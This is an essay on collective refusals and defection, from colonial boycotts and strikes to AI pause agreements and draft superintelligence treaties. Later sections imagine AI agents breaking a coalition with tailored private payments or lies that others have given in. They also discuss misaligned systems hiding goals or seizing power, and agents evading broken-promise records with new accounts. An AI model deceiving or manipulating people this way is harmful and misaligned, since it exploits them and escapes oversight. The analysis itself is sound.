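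Boston's merchants then dropped the condition. On 1 August 1768 they drew up a promise to stop most imports from Britain throughout 1769, and within days all but sixteen merchants in the town had signed. New York's merchants signed a stricter agreement that month, and Philadelphia's joined early in 1769. By that autumn, all of the thirteen colonies except New Hampshire had an agreement.

In the simple model, when a group goes ahead without a holdout, the holdout gains by staying out. But Boston's decision to go ahead seems to have encouraged the other towns to join, perhaps because merchants lost little by refusing at first. The *Boston Non-Importation Agreement* opens with complaints about scarce money, heavy taxes and a bad cod fishery, and some merchants hoped to sell old stock at high prices while nothing new arrived. Customers and tradesmen in other towns also pressed their merchants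 to join.

### Naming the importers

A committee of Boston merchants inspected ships' cargo lists. Signers who had received forbidden goods usually handed them over for storage. The committee published the names of merchants who refused and asked the public to stop buying from them. In October 1769 the town meeting recorded seven names so that later generations would know them. New York's committee locked forbidden goods in a public store. Philadelphia's committee sent them back so that British firms could not stockpile goods in American ports until the boycott ended.

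| Imports from Britain | 1768 | 1769 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | £430,806 | £223,694 | −48% |
| New York | £490,673 | £75,930 | −85% |
| Philadelphia | £441,829 | £204,978 | −54% |

These totals include goods that the agreements allowed, and the New England figure covers two colonies that hardly took part. Imports to the southern colonies rose slightly. Planters had organised the boycott there, but agents of British firms handled much of the trade, and the region had few towns where neighbours could watch these agents.

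The committee's main opponent in Boston was a printer, John Mein, who published cargo lists to show that signers were importing too. Even genuine lists could make signers look like violators, because they did not show which goods the agreement allowed. The merchants answered him item by item. One ship carried goods for 31 importers, but only four were Boston signers, and the committee had an explanation for each. Customs employees still distributed Mein's pamphlets in other colonies, and New York merchants who wanted to resume trade used his figures.

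Importers faced physical threats as well as publication. In January 1770 more than a thousand people marched to the homes and shops of merchants who had taken back their stored goods. A month later, boys set up a figure mocking importers outside one merchant's shop. A customs informer tried to destroy it, then fired into the crowd and killed an eleven-year-old. The import figures therefore reflect fear of both violence and a bad name.

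### New York leaves first

In the spring of 1770, the colonies learned that Parliament was repealing all the new duties except the one on tea. According to Boston 1775's *Non-Importation from the Beginning* (2020), the tea duty alone raised enough to pay the salaries of many customs officers and other royal appointees. The repeal therefore benefited every colony while Britain kept much of what it wanted. Parliament also let New York issue £120,000 in paper money, which other colonies could not do. Whether or not Parliament meant to divide the colonies, this concession to one of them removed the New York merchants' last doubts about resuming trade.

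New York's merchants first asked Boston and Philadelphia to resume importing with them, and both refused. In July the merchants polled the city's residents, declared a majority for importing, and sent orders to Britain within two days. Philadelphia responded by stopping trade with New York in all but five kinds of goods, and meetings in New Jersey and Connecticut passed similar resolutions.

New York did not rejoin the agreement. Philadelphia's importers argued that if they kept refusing to import, New York's merchants would take their customers. They also resented the wine and molasses merchants, whose business the agreement had barely affected. Philadelphia's merchants gave up in September and Boston's in October. The agreements did not require the other ports to quit when one left, but competition between ports had much the same effect.

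### The Continental Association

Four years later, the First Continental Congress organised a second boycott in response to Parliament's punishment of Boston for destroying a cargo of tea. The agreement, reproduced in American Battlefield Trust's *The Articles of Association*, banned imports from Britain and Ireland starting in December 1774 and forbade members to buy any that got through. Exports could continue until September 1775. Under Article 11, every county, city and town was to elect a committee to watch for violations and publish offenders' names, after which everyone would stop dealing with them. Article 14 cut off all trade with any colony in North America that stayed out or broke the agreement, a trade measure against non-parties two centuries before the Montreal Protocol.

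Teaching American History's *The Association Enacted by the First Continental Congress* puts the eventual membership of the local committees at about 7,000. An owner whose goods arrived in the first two months could send them back or have the committee store or sell them. If they were sold, the owner recovered the cost and any profit went to Boston's poor. A merchant who had ordered goods in good faith therefore did not face ruin, but could not profit from the scarcity. Goods that arrived later had to go back unopened.

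English exports to the twelve participating colonies fell from about £2.53 million in 1774 to £82,000 in 1775, a drop of 97 percent. Exports to Georgia, which had not joined the boycott, rose from £57,518 to £133,377. Part of the difference arose because merchants had stocked up in 1774 and war broke out in April 1775.

Article 14 had mixed results. South Carolina cut off trade with Georgia in February 1775, but Georgia joined only after the fighting had begun. St John's, a Georgia parish that supported the boycott, asked for an exemption. The committee in Charleston refused because the article applied to whole colonies. The parish could not manage without trade, so it had to do limited business with the Savannah merchants it had meant to shun, until Congress exempted it in May. Quebec and Nova Scotia probably suffered little, since they could sell their grain and flour in the West Indies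 at higher prices.

A similar threat had worked faster in 1769 against Newport, Rhode Island. New York stopped trading with the town and Philadelphia threatened to do the same, so Newport's merchants signed. Their committee then made little effort to find forbidden goods, because the threat had given the merchants no reason to enforce the agreement once they had signed it.

The Association also failed to make Parliament back down. British merchants and manufacturers petitioned for concessions early in 1775, but the government refused. Although the colonists kept to their refusal almost completely, new orders from Germany, Spain and the Baltic countries had made up for much of the British firms' lost business by the middle of the year.

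### Strike pay and offers to strikers

Strikers go without wages, so unions build up a fund from members' dues and pay those who take part.

Strike funds run down quickly. When the United Auto Workers struck against Ford, General Motors and Stellantis in 2023, it had about $825 million in its fund and paid strikers $500 a week. Paying all of its roughly 146,000 members at the three companies would have used up the money in about eleven weeks. The union instead began with about 13,000 workers at three plants and added more as negotiations continued.

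Employers can hire replacements for strikers. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the US Supreme Court said that an employer may keep the replacements permanently after a strike over pay or conditions. Each striker then has a reason to return before someone else fills the job, even if all the strikers would do better by staying out.

Some employers have increased that pressure by rewarding those who return. During a strike in 1959, the Erie Resistor Corporation offered replacements and returning strikers twenty extra years of seniority for deciding layoffs. The offer cost the company little, because it shifted the risk of layoffs onto workers who stayed out. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful in 1963. But in 1989 it allowed the airline TWA to let flight attendants who had returned during a strike keep their positions ahead of more senior colleagues who had held out. When that strike ended,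 TWA at first recalled only 197 of those who had held out, so the last to give in did worst, as in the models of sequential offers.

### Union devices that Congress banned

Unions have used their contracts with employers to make it harder for workers to abandon a strike. In a closed shop, the employer hires only union members, so a worker whom the union expels for breaking a strike may also lose the job. Unions also got workers at other firms to refuse to handle goods from a company whose workers were on strike. If lorry drivers will not carry a factory's products, replacement workers are of little use to it.

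The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 banned the closed shop. It still allowed contracts that required workers to join the union after they were hired, but it let states prohibit these contracts, and about half now do. Where the contracts are legal, a union can have a worker dismissed only for failing to pay dues or fees, so it cannot use the contract to punish strikebreaking. The Act also prohibited unions from striking or picketing to make a neutral firm stop dealing with the employer in a dispute.

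That left "hot cargo" clauses, in which an employer agreed in advance not to handle another firm's goods. The Landrum–Griffin Act of 1959 banned these too, with exceptions for construction sites and the clothing industry. Supporters of the two laws wanted to protect neutral businesses and workers who did not want to join a union. But the laws also removed penalties that worked like those in the trade models.

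Unions may still fine members who cross a picket line, but the Supreme Court decided in *Pattern Makers' League v. NLRB* (1985) that members can resign during a strike and return to work without paying a fine. The union in that case had fined members about as much as they had earned by going back. A fine that size might have removed the gain from defecting if members could not have escaped it by resigning. A deposit would be harder to escape, provided that members who resigned did not get it back.

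### Giving up a technology together

Parents who want to keep smartphones away from their children often worry that a child without one will be left out. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that began in 2017, asks parents to wait until the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed, and the organisers then tell those families who else has signed. This is an assurance contract with a low threshold. It gives each child some company but does not make each family pivotal, and a parent who gives in pays no penalty. The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many families keep the promise.

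An experiment measured the benefit of leaving social media together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs, then asked the same question assuming that all participating students at the university had been asked to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants deactivate, themselves included. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, so the choices could have real consequences.

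| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if other participants also leave | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

Students without accounts would pay even more for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether the results came from a dislike of technology companies or from the way the questions were framed, and students wanted to keep the map apps. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) published a later version in the *American Economic Review* with the same main finding, that users' welfare from the platforms is positive by the standard measure and negative once the harm to non-users is counted.

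The study is usually cited as a case for coordination, but its second row suggests that coordination may not be enough. Combining the TikTok averages gives the following payoffs, relative to everyone staying on the platform.

| | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Student stays | 0 | +$68 |
| Student leaves | −$59 | +$28 |

The average student would rather have everyone leave together than have no one leave, but would most like to stay while the others leave. An assurance contract could protect students from leaving alone. Keeping them from coming back would also require something like a deposit of more than $40 for the four weeks.

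This calculation may overstate the temptation to return. Only participating students would have left, so someone who stayed could still use the platform to reach friends who were not taking part. If nearly everyone the student knew had gone, the platform might be worth much less than $40. Students also put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at only about 45 percent for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued a joint departure more highly.

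### Refusals that competition law forbids

Businesses and self-employed people who boycott together risk breaking antitrust law, a risk that parents and students mostly do not face. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who regularly defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, then $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The city had few other lawyers ready to do the work, and within about two weeks it agreed to pay $35 for both. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though the fees were low and better pay might have led to better legal defence.

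The lawyers argued that their boycott was a form of political expression. The Court had protected such a boycott in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which Black residents of a Mississippi county refused to buy from white merchants. Supporters of that boycott had stood outside shops, written down the names of Black customers and read them out at meetings, much as the colonial committees had published importers' names. But the residents demanded equal rights, whereas the lawyers wanted more money for themselves. Boston's merchants in 1768 would have been hard to classify, since they had a political demand and also old stock to sell.

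American competition law largely exempts employees' unions, but the exemption does not generally cover independent businesses. Freelance writers who together refused to license their work to AI companies until the price rose could therefore face more legal risk than newspaper staff who went on strike with the same aim.

### Whether AI companies may agree to pause

The same rules could apply to companies that agree to stop developing more capable AI. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

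The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal *per se*, and a pause is an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on the design, and uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett as an example. Under the proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the highest risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract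 with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That would be easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

To hold, a private pause needs firm commitments, checks on compliance and consequences for defectors, but a court could treat each of these as proof of an illegal agreement. Without them, a company has little reason to expect its rivals to stop. Felstead cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

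A safety defence might not succeed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous for their profession. AI companies could reply that the risks they want to avoid are catastrophic and fall mainly on people who never bought their products. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by test results. The companies could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Court condemned output limits in general, but weighed the league's reasons before ruling against it, because sports teams have to agree on some things to have a league at all. AI companies would find it harder to argue that they need a pause to offer their products.

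Even companies that expected to win in court might not want to risk a lawsuit. They could face years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission should explain when they would weigh a pause on its merits. The two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors. He opposes a general exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

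A law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would remove most of the problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. An American statute would also be incomplete, because Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause require developers in several countries to take part.

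## How well AI agents bargain with, persuade and pay people

AI agents trying to end a strike could talk separately with every striker at once, which few employers have enough managers to do. They could tailor each offer to its recipient, keep it private, and make the payment depend on how many others accept. They might also get better at this during the strike. This account of how a refusal might end is conjecture, but researchers have measured how well AI persuades and bargains, and have checked whether agents really pay people.

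### Persuasion by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale.

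The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. The debaters took around 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the length and pace of human messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it. A coalition that controlled the channel, as a union controls its own message board, could impose similar limits. But the outsider will usually choose how to contact members.

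In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. The AI's effect on policy opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

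This fading does little to protect a coalition, because an outsider may need a member to give in only once. For example, a musician who has licensed a catalogue to an AI company cannot easily take it back.

However, giving up part of an unexpected £1 is very different from abandoning one's colleagues. The participants had promised nothing to anyone, had volunteered for the conversations and had heard only one side. Members of a coalition could leave an agent's messages unread, and the coalition could use AI to argue for staying.

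More worryingly, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false. An agent could exploit this by telling each member that the others have already given in, much as Jimmy Hoffa allegedly did with jurors. The lie could undermine an all-or-nothing clause or a trade penalty, but not a deposit that defectors always lose. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such lies, and people may check claims more carefully when their own income is at stake.

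### Bargaining over the price

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then had language models play it from the same starting positions. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players could therefore gain by trading chips they valued less than somebody else did. Each player proposed three trades.

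In the three-colour version of the game, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. Across all versions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent, and a program written for the game achieved 74 to 80 percent. Both language models date from May 2024 and are now old. People and models never played each other, so the scores are a poor guide to what would happen if they did.

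The playing styles differed more than the scores. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models tended to offer more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The special-purpose program asked for more than it offered. Other players often rejected its offers, but it still gained the most.

An outsider using a model that concedes too readily would overpay members to leave the coalition, but they would still leave. Qian and colleagues also suggest pairing language models with programs that estimate what the other side values, which could reduce the overpayment.

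In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain in real time with GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. In March 2026, 78 students at the University of Osaka played ten rounds in which two players divided 100 points. One player proposed a split, and if the other refused, they swapped roles, with up to three proposals per round. Each refusal reduced the value of a later agreement by 40 percent for the first proposer and by 60 percent for the other player.

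A third of the students played against one another, and a third played against the AI. The rest also played against the AI, but under a rule that the AI's earnings could go to another student.

| | Human opponent | AI | AI whose earnings might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer by a student | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 first offers by students | 27 | 9 | 11 |
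| First offers below 50 that students accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

Students offered less to the AI than to one another, but they accepted unequal offers from it just as often. This suggests that members would be no more likely to reject unfair terms from a machine than from a person. Earlier research is mixed. Fu and colleagues cite one study where many people preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money, and another where people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans.

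The 97.6 percent suggests that an agent could get more acceptances by pointing to a person who would benefit. But the instructions told students that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, and did not mention that another student might receive them. Some may have accepted because they hoped to get the points themselves.

GPT-5.4 bargained generously and inflexibly. It offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers, although an opponent who cared only about points, and assumed the AI did too, would have accepted 16. When it rejected a student's first offer, its counteroffer nearly always left it worse off, after the loss from delay, than accepting would have.

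### Offers that vary from person to person

GPT-5.4 made nearly identical offers, which is evidence against the idea that agents tailor their terms by default, but it knew only the rules and the history of the current round. An agent that could read about a member's debts or job might be able to estimate the lowest payment that member would accept. Neither bargaining experiment tested this. In the persuasion experiments, the AI had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so it may not need to tailor its arguments much. Tailored payments would be a greater danger than tailored arguments, because unequal offers greatly reduce the cost of overcoming an all-or-nothing clause or a trade penalty.

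There is better evidence that agents can contact many people and conceal what they are. Some listings on RentAHuman, the website where agents can hire people, offered the same job to as many as 500 workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found that the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of its 303 listings, including all 99 posted through channels meant for software, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them. An agent could also easily make offers privately, though public offers can cost less when a trade penalty enforces the refusal.

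No agent in the bargaining experiments promised a payment that depended on how many other people accepted. The closest example is a RentAHuman job holding up promotional signs, which was run as a contest that paid only three people, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. Software could easily calculate payments that depend on how many people accept, but nobody has tested whether people would understand or believe such an offer.

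Agents have clearly improved at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that those tested against professional debaters were less persuasive than the debaters. There is less evidence that agents have improved at bargaining. The Osaka experiment used a newer model than the chip-trading study, but in a different game, so the results are not comparable. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which are newer than the models they reported on, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade.

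### Whether agents really pay people

Much of the activity on RentAHuman may come from people rather than autonomous agents. Some of the 99 listings that came through software channels appeared in bursts or reused the same wording, which suggests automation, but a person can use those channels too. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed in February 2026, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as asked and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

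On 31 May, YeckehZaare found that 72 of 779 listings for actual tasks had labels naming an agent or bot, and that those 72 appeared under only 20 displayed names. The labels come from users or the platform, and nobody has verified them. More than half of the 779 listings were already cancelled. In August, one rival site had no open listings and another had four.

Gadget Review describes one payment as verified, which went to Pierre Vannier, the head of an AI start-up, for checking files for API keys (codes that let one program use another). The outlet questioned whether autonomous agents were creating the tasks or people were using the site for publicity. A $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco drew 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it after two days.

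There is much more evidence that people would take the work. The 303 listings attracted 50,953 applications, although the median pay was $25 and applicants could not be sure who was hiring. An agent would therefore have little trouble finding people willing to read an offer to pay them for abandoning a strike, though this does not prove that they would accept it.

### Divided people

Disagreement among members about whether to resist at all can threaten a coalition, as can better arguments and larger payments. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing human workers and an opposing movement that wants no such limits. Park and Tegmark were concerned that people whose jobs are already at risk get little support from those who expect to be affected later.

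In the model, the first movement has *m* parts and the second has *n*. The second is *s* times as strong overall, and each movement divides its strength equally among its parts. They fight a series of battles, each between one part from each side, and the first movement's odds of winning each battle are *n* to *sm*. If *x* = *sm*/*n* and *x* is not 1, the first movement's chance of winning the whole conflict is (1 − *x*ᵐ)/(1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ). The next table applies this formula to an opponent that is four times as strong but split into ten parts.

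| Parts in the first movement | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 8% |

Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member, and any member can veto it. A member agrees only if the value of victory, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, exceeds that sacrifice. Going from two parts to one increases the chance by about 21 percentage points, so victory has to be worth about 4.7 times the sacrifice. Members may decline because they care little about the future, underestimate the harm they face or expect to gain if the other side wins. They may also think victory is impossible or certain. A persuasive agent could encourage any of these views.

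The opponents in this model do not pay individual members, but one could model an offer to a defector as an added cost of uniting. The model is too optimistic in that nobody can free ride on a united movement, since unity requires everyone's consent and everyone bears the cost.

Park and Tegmark support their argument with historical cases. In one, the packaging industry created Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organisation that directed attention to individuals' behaviour and away from the companies that produced the waste. Such cases illustrate how an opponent can divide a movement, but they do not test the formula.

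### Competing AIs

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that people could avoid the worst outcomes even if AI systems became too powerful to punish. If there are several such systems and people can move their production between them, a system that takes everything will drive people away. For example, a system might be able to take 100 this year and only 20 a year after people leave, or 40 every year if they stay. It would do better by taking 40 if it valued a gain next year at more than 75% of the same gain now. This protection fails if people cannot leave or if the systems collude.

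Thompson treats humanity as a single player, so the model does not cover offers to individual members of a coalition. Rival AI systems might bid against one another for defectors, which would make members harder to keep. But if every system would benefit from the end of the refusal, each would prefer another to pay for it, and the systems would have a free-rider problem of their own.

In Thompson's bleakest case, a system has only one chance to take what people have. People can respond by producing only enough to live on. This leaves the system nothing extra to take, so if it wants more and is patient enough, it has to pay in advance. Refusing to produce more without advance payment is unusually easy to maintain, because anyone who did so would lose the extra goods. People would still compete for the payments, and Mohseni's result for interchangeable suppliers suggests that this competition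 would drive the price down to about the least they would accept.

### Promises that agents may be unable to make

Some writers on AI safety want people to be able to trade openly with misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. They argue that such a system may hide its goals or fight because nobody has offered it a better choice. A system with only a small chance of seizing power might accept a modest share of resources instead. But each side would have to trust the other to keep its word, and no company or government can make a promise on behalf of all humanity.

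The same lack of trust could protect a refusal coalition. An AI system is not a legal person, so a member could not sue it for a promised payment. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or developer. A member might be able to sue that company or developer, but would first have to identify it and show that it was responsible for the agent's promise. An agent acting against its operator's wishes might have no money of its own. It could also escape its record of broken promises by opening a new account.

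Escrow, which RentAHuman already offers, can replace some of this trust. The Decoder reports that workers on the site receive stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. An outsider could deposit money in escrow to back its contingent offers, but someone would still have to decide when the money was due. On RentAHuman, the person or agent who posted a task can close it as completed without filling any places. A program on a blockchain could pay out the money automatically, but it would need a reliable report of how many strikers had gone back to work.

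Members' doubts about an agent's promises don't protect against money paid in advance. Paying in advance costs the outsider much more than making a conditional offer that members believe, but a well-funded company could easily afford it.

Thompson suggests that even a misaligned system might accept binding limits on what it could take, because people would then produce more. The tools for enforcing such limits, such as escrow or a legal right to make contracts, could also make an AI's offers to defectors more believable. A coalition might want these tools for a collective agreement with the AI, but it would have to prevent the AI from using them to make separate deals with members.

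## Draft AI treaties and conditional pledges that use these devices

Most AI agreements drafted so far are refusals to build certain systems. The main temptation to defect is the lead a member would gain over rival companies and states, and nobody has to offer it that lead. If a coalition instead refused to work for AI agents or sell them data, the agents themselves could tempt members to defect by offering each one a separate price.

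Much of the design carries over from one case to the other, because both kinds of coalition have to decide how many members they need before they start, what they can deny to those who stay out, and what members should lose if they leave. Methods of checking compliance carry over less well. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count, whereas a person who sells an agent some data or an afternoon's work leaves much less evidence.

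A single defection may also do far more harm when the refusal is about building AI. In the ten-member example, each of the others loses 1 if one member defects, and nine refusals are still worth having. The people drafting AI treaties fear that one defector could destroy everything, which also changes the temptation to defect. Suppose a government thinks that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of destroying all that it values. If nobody else will build it, the gamble is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than a ninth of what the government would lose. If it expects a rival to go ahead anyway, refusing no longer avoids the danger, and it may as well try to be first. Governments that share this fear mainly need assurance that the others will refuse, but a government that doesn't share it will defect unless a penalty makes defecting unattractive.

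### A treaty that starts with two countries

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt that might last for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, which published the draft in November 2025.

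The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Owners would have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. According to MIRI's *Summary*, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each monitored run. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would govern by unanimous consent.

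Other countries would join later, so in effect only the United States and China have to join for the treaty to start. This avoids most of the trouble that the test-ban treaty has had with its list of 44 countries, but either of the two could still block the treaty from starting. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt needs both. If the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

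Members would therefore pressure countries that stayed out. They would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-parties, and ban imports of AI services developed there. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs covered. Holdouts with many chips would next face economic sanctions and visa bans. In extreme cases, Article XII allows cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

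The treaty requires members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others against non-signatories, so no member has to carry out these penalties itself. Members could therefore leave enforcement to others, the same free riding that weakens trade penalties generally. The problem may be smaller here, because the United States and China would each have their own security reasons to act.

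A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help to neutralise its chip clusters before it goes. Afterwards it remains subject to the measures in Article XII if it tries to build superintelligence. Losing the chips would work somewhat like losing a deposit, except that the chips would be in the member's own territory, where its soldiers could keep the inspectors out, rather than with a third party. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they chose to leave existing chips in place so that people could go on using today's AI. They rely on monitoring and enforcement to stop a sudden attempt to build superintelligence. If members instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild.

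### Whether partial adoption could be enough

Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries. MIRI has also argued, in a separate post, that the treaty could work without every country's signature. The two claims are consistent if members can stop countries that haven't signed from building superintelligence.

The argument rests on how few firms make advanced chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and three Korean and American firms dominate the market for the memory these chips use. China is trying to reproduce each step but is making slow progress. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art chips.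 Monitoring would keep non-parties from renting the coalition's chips, and the chips they already own would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist the banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, so a rogue state would have to offer them more. An outsider that pays members to defect creates the same kind of bidding contest, but here the coalition has more money than its rival.

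The plan is seriously vulnerable to better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, four years from now 16 chips could do what takes about 1,300 today, and a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would become dangerous. The treaty restricts its members' research for this reason, but countries outside it could continue theirs. MIRI replies that a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage.

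MIRI also warns that if one state seems close to superintelligence and the others aren't sure they can stop it, they may abandon the treaty and join the race. A state that expects to win that race is much less deterred by the others' threat to quit if it leaves.

The historical comparison is also less reassuring than MIRI suggests. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond when a state pursues a forbidden technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The non-proliferation treaty could survive that failure, whereas by MIRI's reasoning an agreement on superintelligence could not survive a single failure of that kind.

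No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not yet exist. They propose building up to it in stages, which begin with transparency and include secure channels between American and Chinese officials. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This matches one of MIRI's early steps, but it does not limit either country's training runs.

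A coalition against AI agents would have an even more direct use for control over chips, because agents cannot run without them. The people most likely to join, such as writers, drivers or boycotting customers, do not control chipmaking suppliers like ASML. Their governments might be able to act for them, which would make the private refusal more like a treaty.

### Starting without the superpowers

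Another proposal, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, is for middle powers, meaning countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence. It does not assume that the United States or China will cooperate at first. Without an agreement, a middle power may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty.

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. This works like the Montreal Protocol's threshold and doesn't require any particular country to join. The European Union and India together would just meet both conditions. Before the agreement took effect, early signers would bear few of its burdens and could show one another that they were willing to take part. If the threshold only determines when the agreement starts, it would not deter members from leaving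 later.

Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. An American company that kept racing would lose customers in every member country. If a non-member crossed a series of published red lines in AI research, the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the coalition. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The proposal leaves the inspection of chips and training runs to a separate framework, such as the one in MIRI's draft.

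The drafters expect membership to tip, as in the trade-penalty models, until one superpower can badly weaken the other by joining. But they concede that a superpower might put up with even total isolation for a while if it believes superintelligence is within reach. Superintelligence might give it permanent dominance, which could be worth more to it than all its trade.

Another objection to the proposal is that the United States could pressure members one at a time, by offering a trade deal to a country that left or threatening tariffs against one that stayed. In the ten-member example, an outsider can win over a member by paying it to leave or by making it equally costly to stay. A threat costs the outsider less if it works, because the outsider doesn't have to carry it out.

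A great power would also know which members to win over first, because much of a middle-power coalition's leverage would come from the few that control part of the chip supply. If the United States won over the Netherlands, it would keep its access to ASML's machines however many other countries stayed in the coalition. A threshold based on GDP and population does not protect the coalition from losing that one member.

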